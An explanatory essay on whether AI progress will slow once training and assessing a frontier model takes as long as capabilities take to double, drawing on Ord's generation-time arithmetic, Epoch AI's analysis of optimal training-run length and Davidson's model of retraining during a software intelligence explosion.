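# Whether AI progress will slow once training and assessing a model takes as long as capabilities take to double

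## The argument and what it predicts

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI companies now run a partial version of this process. Their models help write the code for new models, produce training data for them and carry out experiments.

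A model cannot help with AI research until it exists, and making a leading one takes months. By several measures, AI capabilities have also been doubling every few months. The argument, roughly, is that if every new model needs months of training and assessment before it can contribute, then perhaps progress cannot keep accelerating once capabilities double in about that time. This intuitive version of the argument has a flaw that takes a little arithmetic to see.

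### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. The ones behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with a design and a great deal of data, mostly text. During the training run, also called pretraining, a data centre processes the data continuously, for several months in the case of the largest models, and makes small changes to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model can imitate what people write on the internet. To do that well, it has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

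After the main training run comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes post-training as far shorter than the main run, but growing, and increasingly a source of new capabilities in its own right. Developers then assess the model and use it, including to help design its successor.

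The generation time is the time taken by one full cycle of designing, training, assessing and using a model. The philosopher Toby Ord took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) he treats it as the neglected quantity in the subject.

"Assessment" covers two activities that affect the generation time very differently. The first is training feedback, the evidence that a change made the model better. Developers and the training process both depend on this evidence to improve the model, so the time it takes is always part of the generation time. Feedback can be quick in coding and mathematics, where a computer can run the program or check the answer, but it can be slow in other fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays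 an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Safety testing checks whether a model is dangerous or misbehaves, for example by helping someone mount a cyberattack or by deceiving its users. It adds to the generation time only if the developer waits for the results. A company can delay a public release for testing while its own researchers already use the model, in which case the tests hold up customers but don't slow the loop. Outside testing may come later still. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements may not appear for some time after a release and that it skips some models entirely.

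### The premises

The argument has no standard statement. The nearest thing to one is a passage in Forethought's analysis on training time as a possible bottleneck. Ord supplies the mathematics, and other writers supply evidence for single steps. Assembled from these parts, the argument runs:

1. Better AI speeds up AI research.
2. An improvement speeds up later research only after it has passed through training and assessment and become part of a working model.
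3. Training and assessment take some minimum time, however good the researchers are.
4. So the capability doubling time cannot keep falling.

The first premise is well supported. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes Claude. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, summarises the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*: progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI is probably most of the reason it is still that fast. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

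The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can improve an AI system without retraining its model. They can write better prompts or better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Ord estimates that a loop of improvement takes seconds through scaffolding, months through better pretraining, and decades through a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines. If the quick loops could sustain progress by themselves, the argument would fail. Ord doubts that they can, because an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanged model would probably make some gains and then stop improving. Forethought is more open to the idea, and points out that a training bottleneck would give the whole field a strong incentive to look for ways around it.

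On the third premise, Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. That seems right, but a minimum of three months and a minimum of three days would both satisfy the premise, and they lead to very different futures. The current length of training runs isn't good evidence of where the minimum lies, because developers have been choosing longer runs and may be able to shorten them again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

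Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Each generation could take a fixed six months but bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the doubling time would keep falling. The argument also needs the premise that the gain per generation does not keep growing. The passage in Forethought includes this premise: training time dampens progress if each generation can create systems "only so much more intelligent than themselves" and also needs a lengthy training process. If either condition fails, the doubling time can keep falling.

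### Generation time and doubling time

Call the generation time T. Call the gain per generation g, meaning the factor by which some measure of capability rises from one generation to the next. Call the doubling time of that measure D. Multiplying by g amounts to log₂(g) doublings (the base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to g). The generation takes time T to deliver all of them, so each one takes, on average,

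D = T / log₂(g)

Ord gives the same relation. Suppose the generation time T is six months and each generation multiplies capability by g = 4. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so the doubling time D is three months, half the generation time. This is possible because D describes the average rate of growth. Capability rises fourfold in one step every six months, and no model with twice the capability has to appear at three months.

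D equals T when g is 2, so the loop takes as long as capabilities take to double when each generation doubles the measure. Nothing in the relation makes that point a barrier. If T stops falling and g settles at a constant value, D will stop falling too, but it will settle near T only if g is near 2.

The strongest point in the argument's favor is that, under this relation, continued acceleration becomes very demanding if T stays fixed. With T at six months, reducing D from three months to one and a half requires raising g from 4 to 16. The next halving of D requires a g of 256, and the one after that requires 65,536. Each halving of the doubling time squares the required gain per generation. Shortening the loop is far less demanding, since halving T halves D without changing g.

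The first premise, however, is also a reason to expect g to rise. If AI makes researchers faster, they find more improvements in each six months, and the next model gets all of them at once. They may not find enough to keep squaring the gain, because easy ideas run out. But Ord proves that a loop of fixed length can mathematically support growth whose doubling time shrinks towards zero, though never growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

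Anyone who says that D has met T has to name the measure of capability, because g and D depend on the scale used, while T is in months whatever the test. If one score is always the square of another, a generation that multiplies the first score by 4 multiplies the second by 16. With a T of six months, the first then doubles every three months and the second every one and a half. The choice of score can also determine whether D is above or below T. If T is two months and a generation multiplies the first score by 1.5, that score doubles in about 3.4 months, which is longer than T, and the second doubles in about 1.7, which is shorter. Ord gives the real example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs improved exponentially.

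### How long a model takes and how often models appear

Most generation times are not public, and estimating them from public release dates gives the wrong answer when a developer is preparing several models at once.

A developer that needs six months to make a model and starts a new one every two months has three under way at any time and releases one every two months. If each is four times as capable as the model released when work on it began, then each release is about 1.6 times (the cube root of 4) as capable as the one immediately before it. D is still three months and T is still six. Overlapping the work makes the improvements smaller and more frequent but doesn't change the average rate of progress.

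Overlap can shorten the loop more usefully if researchers can still add improvements they find after a training run has begun, for instance during post-training. A model that appears in month six may then include research from month four. The argument depends on the delay between a better model becoming available and the research results it makes possible reaching the next model. This delay can be much shorter than the time it takes to prepare any one model.

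Release dates reveal little about how long a model took to train and assess, as a case from early 2026 shows. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its time horizon was about 12 hours, against about 5 for the earlier model. (METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time.) Those figures imply a doubling time of about two months, though Cotra did not take this at face value because the confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even perfect measurements would have given only the doubling time, D, and not the time spent training and assessing each model. Work on Opus 4.6 may have begun long before Opus 4.5 came out, or the two may have shared a training run and differed in post-training.

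dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum comment, suspected an arrangement of this second kind in METR's data on Anthropic, because two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. That is a guess from a chart. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. For now outsiders have to work with scraps of this sort.

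### Three possible outcomes

"Progress will slow" could mean several things, and the disagreement is easier to follow with three of them set apart.

The first is a limit on how short the doubling time (D) can get. D falls as AI takes over more of the research, then levels off near the time needed for training and assessment (T), because these now take up most of the loop and cannot get shorter. Capabilities then keep growing exponentially at a steady rate. Ord finds a version of this plausible, in which the generation time has a minimum and each generation brings the same proportional gain.

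A drag is a weaker effect, in which growth is slower than it would be without the delay but may still accelerate. Forethought leans toward this view of what it calls a software intelligence explosion, which is accelerating progress from AI improving AI software while the hardware stays roughly fixed. It concludes that the need to train new systems would probably delay such an explosion but probably not prevent it.

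Alternatively, the effect may be negligible, because runs shorten or overlap fast enough to keep the delay from slowing progress. In an example from Forethought, training runs last two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The developer could put the whole gain into a more capable model, or cut the run to a third of its length and put the remaining factor of 10 into capability.

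We can measure capabilities by effective compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) and assume, for simplicity, that the training run is the entire loop. The first choice gives a run (T) of two months and a thirtyfold gain (g), so the doubling time (D) is about 12 days. The second gives a run of 20 days and a tenfold gain, so the doubling time is about 6 days. However, repeating the second choice requires finding the next thirtyfold improvement in 20 days instead of two months.

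| Outcome | Doubling time (D) | Generation time (T) | Gain per generation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Falls, then levels off near T | Falls to a floor and stays there | Settles at about 2 |
| Drag | Falls more slowly than it would without the delay, or stops falling for a while | Falls slowly or not at all | Must rise for D to fall while T is stuck |
| No effect | Follows the path it would take without the delay | Falls about as fast as D, or overlap shortens it in practice | Need not change |

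D alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. A falling D is evidence against a limit at that level, but it is consistent with both a drag and no effect. Telling those two apart also requires knowing T and modeling how fast progress would have been without the delay, since nobody can observe that speed.

D does not rise in any of the three, either. If doubling times lengthened, the cause would probably be something else, such as ideas getting harder to find. Epoch AI has separately argued that growth in computing power will slow because investors will commit money in steps, checking the returns before each new one, and because larger projects take longer to complete. Both effects would occur even if AI gave researchers no help. A slowdown in 2027, for example, would therefore not by itself prove that the loop had reached its limit.

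### The two times in 2025 and 2026

The question matters in practice only if D and T are fairly close. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the time to train a new leading model at about three months and called this the main delay in the software loop. Loops that run through hardware are slower, because producing a stock of new chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so D was somewhat over six months. In November 2026 Newsroom America gave a shorter figure, a doubling every four months in METR's original plot, and reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the updated version. The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more allowance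 for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, although ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of bias without more data.

If D is four months, it is only about a month longer than Forethought's estimate of training time. That estimate dates from 2025 and excludes design and assessment. If a whole generation took only three months, it would multiply time horizons by about 1.7, and a limit near T would leave D little further to fall. If design and assessment bring T to six months, g is about 2.8 and D is already well below T. Forethought's 2025 analysis also estimated that effective training compute was doubling about every three months, so on that measure the doubling time already matched the training time.

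Progress would still be fast if it were limited to its present pace, because with D steady at four months, time horizons would grow eightfold a year. If D halved once more, they would grow 64-fold a year.

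## How long training runs last and what limits them

A developer who wants a better model can start training today, or wait a few months and start with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used that choice to work out how long a run can last before it stops being worthwhile. Their ceiling of 14 to 15 months, calculated for Epoch AI a few months before ChatGPT came out, is out of date. Their reasoning holds up better, and it implies that developers should shorten their runs as progress speeds up.

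### The longest run worth doing

Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and the developer trains it with whatever technology exists when the run begins. Let L be the length of the run in years, and let the technology improve exponentially at a rate r. (Something that grows tenfold a year has an r of ln 10, or about 2.3.) A longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. Starting L years before the deadline means giving up a factor of exp(rL) in quality. Effective compute is the length of the run times the quality of the technology, so

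effective compute ∝ L · exp(−rL)

Starting a day earlier adds a fraction 1/L to the training time, with L in days, and takes a fraction r off the quality, with r per day. The extra day stops paying for itself once 1/L has fallen to r, so the best length is

L = 1/r

Calculus gives the same answer, since the derivative exp(−rL)(1 − rL) is zero when L = 1/r. Technology that grows at rate r doubles every ln 2 / r years, so the best run lasts 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. If the technology improves tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months and the best run lasts 5.2 months. If it improves a hundredfold a year, those times fall to 1.8 and 2.6 months. A developer who trains for longer than this will lose to a rival who starts later and finishes on the same day.

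The ceiling on run length depends heavily on which technology the developer has to fix at the start. If only the chips are fixed, the ceiling is 3.6 years, because their performance per dollar was improving rather slowly. Sevilla and colleagues also included algorithmic progress, using an older estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years, and got 14 to 15 months. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, and got 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

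| What the developer fixes at the start | Growth rate r, per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (2022 estimate) | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms (2022) | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget (2022) | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms (2025) | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Anything that improves 10 times a year | 2.30 | 5.2 months |
| Anything that improves 100 times a year | 4.61 | 2.6 months |

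The tenfold row is close to recent conditions. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power behind frontier runs has grown about 3.2 times a year, excluding changes in run length. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives nearly 10. (METR's time horizons have grown at about the same pace, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but they measure the results of training rather than the inputs that r covers.) So the limit is roughly 5.2 months for a developer who cannot change anything after the run starts, including the number of chips.

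If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, from a 3-fold gain a year to a 9-fold gain, while chips improved no faster than before, the 8.6-month ceiling on training runs would fall to 4.8 months. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast, the ceiling would fall to about one month. This weakens the argument that training time will stop the technology's doubling time from falling, because training time tends to fall along with it when developers follow the formula.

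Under the formula, the technology improves by a factor of e, about 2.7, during a run of the best length. A developer who does one such run after another, with the same budget each time, therefore gets 2.7 times as much effective compute from each run as from the last. By that measure, the doubling time is only 0.69 of the training time, so the developer is already past the supposed crossing point.

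When r doubles, the best training run is half as long, and the finished model has half the effective compute it would otherwise have had, relative to the technology of its day. The developer loses this doubling only once. At growth of a hundredfold a year, a doubling takes 1.8 months, so the setback is fairly mild.

A more serious limitation is that L = 1/r gives a maximum run length, whereas the argument depends on a minimum. The formula allows a run of one day, but the supply of chips rules that out for the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents a small fraction of the available chips should wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many of them, because most of the work can be done in parallel. But if a developer's model already needs most of the chips the developer can get, the run can be shortened only by accepting less compute or finding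 more chips.

A developer may readily accept less compute because, under the formula, effective compute falls slowly near the best run length. A run of half that length, finishing on the same day, still gets 82% of the maximum effective compute. In exchange for the 18% loss, the developer has more time to work on the design and less to lose if the run goes wrong. Large runs do go wrong. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log for its OPT model, which records that the team could not keep a 128-node cluster training for more than a day or two at a time.

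Developers also may not work to fixed deadlines. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, so among the runs that finish in any given quarter, the one with the most compute will be the one whose length was closest to optimal. That seems a reasonable defence of a ceiling on run length, but it is a weaker guide to how long runs will actually be. A developer that buys its chips late can keep using them for the next model, and the formula counts only their use for the current one.

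### How long runs have been

From 2020 to 2025, runs got longer while progress was getting faster, which looks like the opposite of what the formula recommends. But the runs were well below the ceiling, so developers could still gain by lengthening them. On the trend of 1.4 times a year, which Epoch AI fitted to 38 models, frontier runs would meet the ceiling of about nine months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In a separate projection, Epoch AI treated one year as the limit and got March 2029, with an interval from February 2028 to November 2030. (The overview of that analysis gives a much wider interval, 2026 to 2036.)

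Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. Its growth rates imply a smaller share. Compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.8 a year and run length by a factor of 1.4, which is a little over a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, although the two rates come from different samples of models. If runs stopped getting longer, annual compute growth would fall from a factor of 4.8 to about 3.2, unless developers added chips faster. If runs got shorter, it would fall further.

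Thin evidence from 2026 suggests that training runs may have stopped lengthening early. On Epoch AI's trend, a frontier run should have taken about seven months by late 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, puts outside estimates of the very largest runs at three to four months. This matches Forethought's estimate from a year earlier and is well under even the 5.2-month ceiling. gw also infers a gap of five to six months between two OpenAI base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained). The first was code-named Spud, and the second was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model from the same pretraining run. The gap is long enough for some preparation and a run of three to four months, but the runs may have overlapped, so it doesn't show how long either one took.

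On 18 July 2026 Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI would finish the initial training of a version of its Grok model with two trillion parameters, or weights, the following week, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). The previous base model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, had finished in May. The two runs therefore ended two or three months apart, which again could mean that they were short or that they overlapped.

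The Grok dates are more informative about post-training. After May, the 1.5-trillion-parameter model went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and by 18 July Musk was describing it as the current model, Grok 4.5, so all of post-training took less than three months. It may have taken closer to two if this was the base of the joint model that SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor hoped to launch on 8 July (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*).

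At research scale, reinforcement learning is much quicker. The experiments in *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) took about 7 days for models with 1.5 billion parameters and about 10 days for models with 7 billion or 32 billion, on at most 64 of the faster chips used. These times do not apply to frontier developers, who use far larger models and far more chips, but they make it unlikely that reinforcement learning inherently takes at least several months.

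### Larger projects take longer to build

If developers can no longer get more compute from longer runs, they need more or better chips, and larger orders take longer to fill. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, and building a data centre for around $3 billion takes one to two years. Spending $300 billion would require the chip industry to build new factories, which takes four or five years.

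Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times push the date to about 2035. The size of this delay is quite uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give a date of about 2032. The rest of the delay depends on how the waits add up from one round of investment to the next. Epoch AI also allows that lead times could grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase. Builders can sometimes move much faster than usual, as xAI did when it put up its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

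The chip market showed little sign of the slowdown by late 2026. In October, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is weak evidence against the slowdown, because the figure covers the whole industry and most purchases are well below the size at which the longest waits begin.

Lead times for chips and buildings are part of the slow loop. A developer can still pursue better algorithms on the chips it has, though with less compute for experiments. Lead times affect the length of training runs only indirectly. If chips improve and budgets grow more slowly, r falls, and developers gain less by waiting for better technology. Epoch AI notes that runs could then last more than a year. A hardware slowdown might therefore lengthen training runs while faster algorithms shorten them.

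### Improvements that do not wait for a new run

The calculation so far assumes that the developer settles everything about a run on its first day. If an improvement can be added partway through, it no longer counts toward r, so longer runs become worthwhile. It also doesn't have to wait for the next run, so run length affects the pace of progress less. For example, a nine-month run that incorporates new discoveries every few weeks may delay research less than a three-month run that incorporates none.

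If a developer can add chips during a training run, it has no reason to delay the start until more money arrives, because it can buy the extra chips then. Epoch AI now thinks developers can do this with some engineering effort, so its 8.6-month ceiling on run length leaves out growing budgets. A May 2026 addition to the 2022 analysis covers the case where chips can change during the run but algorithms cannot. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 if nothing can change.

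Data may be a bigger exception. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 to see which had contributed more. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A recipe includes the model's architecture, which is hard to change once training has begun, but data the model has not yet seen is easier to change.

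If improvements to both the recipe and the data had to wait for a new run, these figures and Epoch AI's rate for chips would put the best run length at about 13 months. If only the recipe and the chips had to wait, it would be about 23 months. The second figure is too high, because better data that arrives in month six can't improve the first five months of training. Patel and Han's experiments were also tiny by frontier standards. Still, a large share of what people call algorithmic progress may not be fixed at the start of a run, although the formula assumes it is.

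Post-training is the most important exception, because it can improve a model whose pretraining finished long ago. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies turned to it because a very large pretraining run ties up their chips for months, while training existing models to reason gave comparable gains, for a time, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

OpenAI has since published data that show how far this went. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss excludes the effect of reinforcement learning, which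 makes it useful for separating pretraining from reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. METR's time horizons doubled roughly five times over a period of almost three years. The wait for a better base model probably did not set the pace of progress in those years.

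OpenAI measured the loss on only a small sample of its own code, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Open-weight models, which anyone can test because their developers publish the weights, provide separate evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models whose base predicted text equally well, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a whole. Progress was therefore about 52% as fast when this measure of the base was held fixed, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture.

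The 52% figure partly supports and partly weakens the argument about training time. About half of recent progress among these models did not require a base model that predicted text any better, so it could have come from the shorter loop of post-training. The other half did come with better base models, so a developer who stopped making them would presumably progress more slowly. Ivanov doubts that anyone can safely apply the figure to closed frontier models, or to a future in which all progress had to come from post-training.

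Pretraining has also become important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity in OpenAI's series fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times as fast. gw thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and carried out several larger runs, possibly overlapping. If that is right, the recent pace will be hard to sustain. Even so, base models in OpenAI's series improved faster than ever before, while the largest runs probably still took three or four months.

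## Davidson's model of retraining each generation from scratch

People still did much of the research behind the base models of 2026, and the wait for training might matter more once AI does all the research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined that case in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). He concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress but not stop it. He called the work a rough research note, and its two calculations give different delays, about 20% from simple algebra and a factor of two or three from a spreadsheet.

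### From five doublings to six

Davidson measures progress in doublings of software, which here means everything that improves AI apart from more chips. Software doubles when researchers find an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware. Once AI does all the research, each doubling provides more AI labour to look for the next one, but the next one is also harder to find because the easy improvements have already been made. Davidson's median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

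Davidson and Houlden derive that five in a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only 0.3 of a doubling, or about 23%, because the extra researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. They also assume that doubling all the research effort to date yields 2.5 doublings of software. On these assumptions, each doubling of software adds 0.3 of a doubling to the pace through extra researchers and removes 0.3/2.5, or 0.12, because ideas become harder to find. The net gain is 0.18 of a doubling, so the pace doubles after about 5.6 software doublings, or very roughly five.

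Their median for the returns to research is 1.2, which by the same arithmetic gives 20 doublings instead of five. They think progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating, and 2.5 is close to the median among the cases where it does. So the figure of five describes a fairly typical software explosion, if one happens.

Davidson then adds retraining. Each cycle now has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it, and both must take half as long for the whole cycle to go twice as fast. Five doublings of software halve the research step. The developer uses a sixth doubling to shorten training rather than to increase capability. When training is twice as efficient, an equally capable model takes half the computation to train, and so half the time.

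A short calculation shows why the delay is about 20%. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month. If the pace of progress doubles every five doublings, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and an infinite series of them takes 7.7 months. If the pace doubles every six, each takes 89% as long and the series takes 9.2 months, which is 19% longer. Real software would reach some limit before then, but the comparison still shows how much retraining slows progress.

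Retraining always adds one to the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, so it matters most when that number is small and the explosion would have been fastest. Going from ten doublings to eleven changes little. In the most aggressive case Davidson considers, the number rises from one to two, and the developer uses half of its software gains to shorten training runs. If the first doubling takes one month, the whole series of doublings then takes 3.4 months instead of 2.

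Davidson and Houlden also put the extra doubling into a larger simulation, which draws its assumptions at random from wide ranges, and it hardly changed the results. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of fitting in at least ten years rose from 17% to 19%. These chances may have risen because the rule also lets developers use longer training runs when progress slows, which lessens the slowdown, but differences this small could also be random.

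### What the spreadsheet adds

The spreadsheet begins on the day AI takes over the research. A developer has just trained a model that can do it, using 10²⁹ arithmetic operations over 100 days. Algorithms' efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. Davidson compares two scenarios. In one, every improvement takes effect immediately, and all the computing power that trained the model goes into research. In the other, half of that computing power goes into research and half into retraining.

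This retraining adds to the training the model already has instead of starting from scratch, and each new operation counts for more as the algorithms improve. However, the original 100 days of training count for no more than before, and at first they make up most of the total. After 60 days the algorithms are four times as efficient, but the model's effective training has grown by only 60%. It reaches 2.5 times its original level on day 100 and 13 times on day 200. (Those figures come from Davidson's table. His text gives larger gains, of more than 3 times and 100 times, so the details deserve little weight.) The better model does research faster, which makes its own training more effective, and growth accelerates.

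Davidson records how many months pass before capability reaches infinity, which stands in for whatever limit the real process would meet first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, 100-day first run | Months with retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

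If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long in every row. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within 10 months unless training runs have already become shorter before it starts or improvements that don't require retraining are large.

Davidson's main comparison, 5 months without retraining and 16 with it, assumes that the pace of progress doubles every three software doublings. His median estimate is slower, at about five software doublings, but he gives no spreadsheet result for it. Extending the pattern in the table to five gives roughly 10 months without retraining and nearly three years with it.

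Retraining that truly started from scratch would take longer still. Suppose the developer starts a new run on day 60, using half its computing power and algorithms four times as efficient as the original ones. After 100 days of training, on day 160, it has a model with twice the effective training of the original. The continuously trained model in the spreadsheet passes that level before day 100. The new run takes longer because it discards the earlier training and, if its algorithms are fixed on the first day, can't use later improvements. Ege Erdil, who doubts that a software explosion would get very far, has built a version of the spreadsheet with retraining from scratch. Davidson mentions this version but doesn't give its results.

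### Gradual or sudden automation

The 20% delay and the threefold delay come from similar assumptions about research, and differ mainly in how much developers have shortened training runs before AI takes over research. The algebra behind the 20% delay suits a world where automation arrives gradually. It assumes that developers halve the training time whenever the pace of progress doubles, so a run that took 100 days in 2025 takes 10 once progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheet behind the threefold delay suits a world where automation arrives as a surprise, because it starts with progress already ten times as fast and a run that still takes 100 days.

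The delay from retraining depends on how long the training run is relative to the time software takes to double. In the spreadsheet, software starts out doubling about once a month, so a 100-day run lasts about three doubling times, and the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. A 30-day run lasts about one doubling time, and the explosion takes about twice as long. The 30-day results are the nearest thing in Davidson's work to a direct test of what happens when training takes as long as capabilities take to double, and they show that progress still accelerates.

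Developments since 2025 do not fully match either account. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests gradual automation, but the largest training runs do not seem to have become shorter.

Developers would have good reason to shorten training runs before progress became ten times as fast. Under the formula of Sevilla and colleagues, the best run lasts about 1.44 times as long as the technology takes to double, or about six weeks if software doubles every month. That is between the two run lengths in the spreadsheet and closer to 30 days. A delay of somewhat over twofold therefore seems a better guess than 20% or threefold, as long as training can build on earlier training as the spreadsheet assumes.

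### How short a run can get

Davidson assumes that developers can finish training sooner by spreading it over more chips. He doesn't test this assumption, and he notes that if it is false, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

The developer in the five-to-six calculation does not need extra chips, because each halving of the run time comes from halving the computation. But training updates the weights many times in sequence, and each update starts from the result of the last. Thousands of chips can share the work of one update, but they cannot begin the next until it is finished. Reducing the number of updates therefore helps more than reducing the computation in each one, which eventually leaves the chips spending most of their time passing results to one another.

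Training runs probably have a minimum length, and its effect depends on how short it is. In Davidson's median case, the length of a run halves with every six doublings of software. Shortening a run from 100 days to about three takes five halvings, and therefore 30 doublings, or a billionfold improvement in software. That is a large part of the improvement Davidson and Houlden think is possible, since they guess that software's limits are between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold above the first AI that can automate research. A three-day minimum might therefore take effect only near the end of the process. A 50-day minimum would take effect after six doublings, when software was 64 times better. After that, the doubling time could keep falling only if the gain per generation rose.

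Many training runs can fit into a limited period even if they shorten gradually. In a longer Forethought analysis, Davidson and Daniel Eth give an example in which the first run takes two months. If each run is 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they will fit into eight. Eth and Davidson concede that this might not be possible, since developers would have to use part of their efficiency gains to shorten runs and still have enough left for progress to accelerate. Ord points out that any minimum generation time, however short, rules out growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

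### Research and training at the same time

The five-to-six calculation also treats research and training as consecutive steps. This made little difference in early 2025 because, according to Davidson, a year or two passed between frontier models, much longer than a training run. Suppose research takes 12 months and training takes 3. If research becomes ten times as fast and training stays the same, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 4.2, most of which is training. Progress is then about 3.6 times as fast rather than ten times.

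Developers do not stop research while a model trains, as Davidson acknowledges, so assuming that they do exaggerates the delay. The exaggeration may be small, because the old model still does the research until the run ends.

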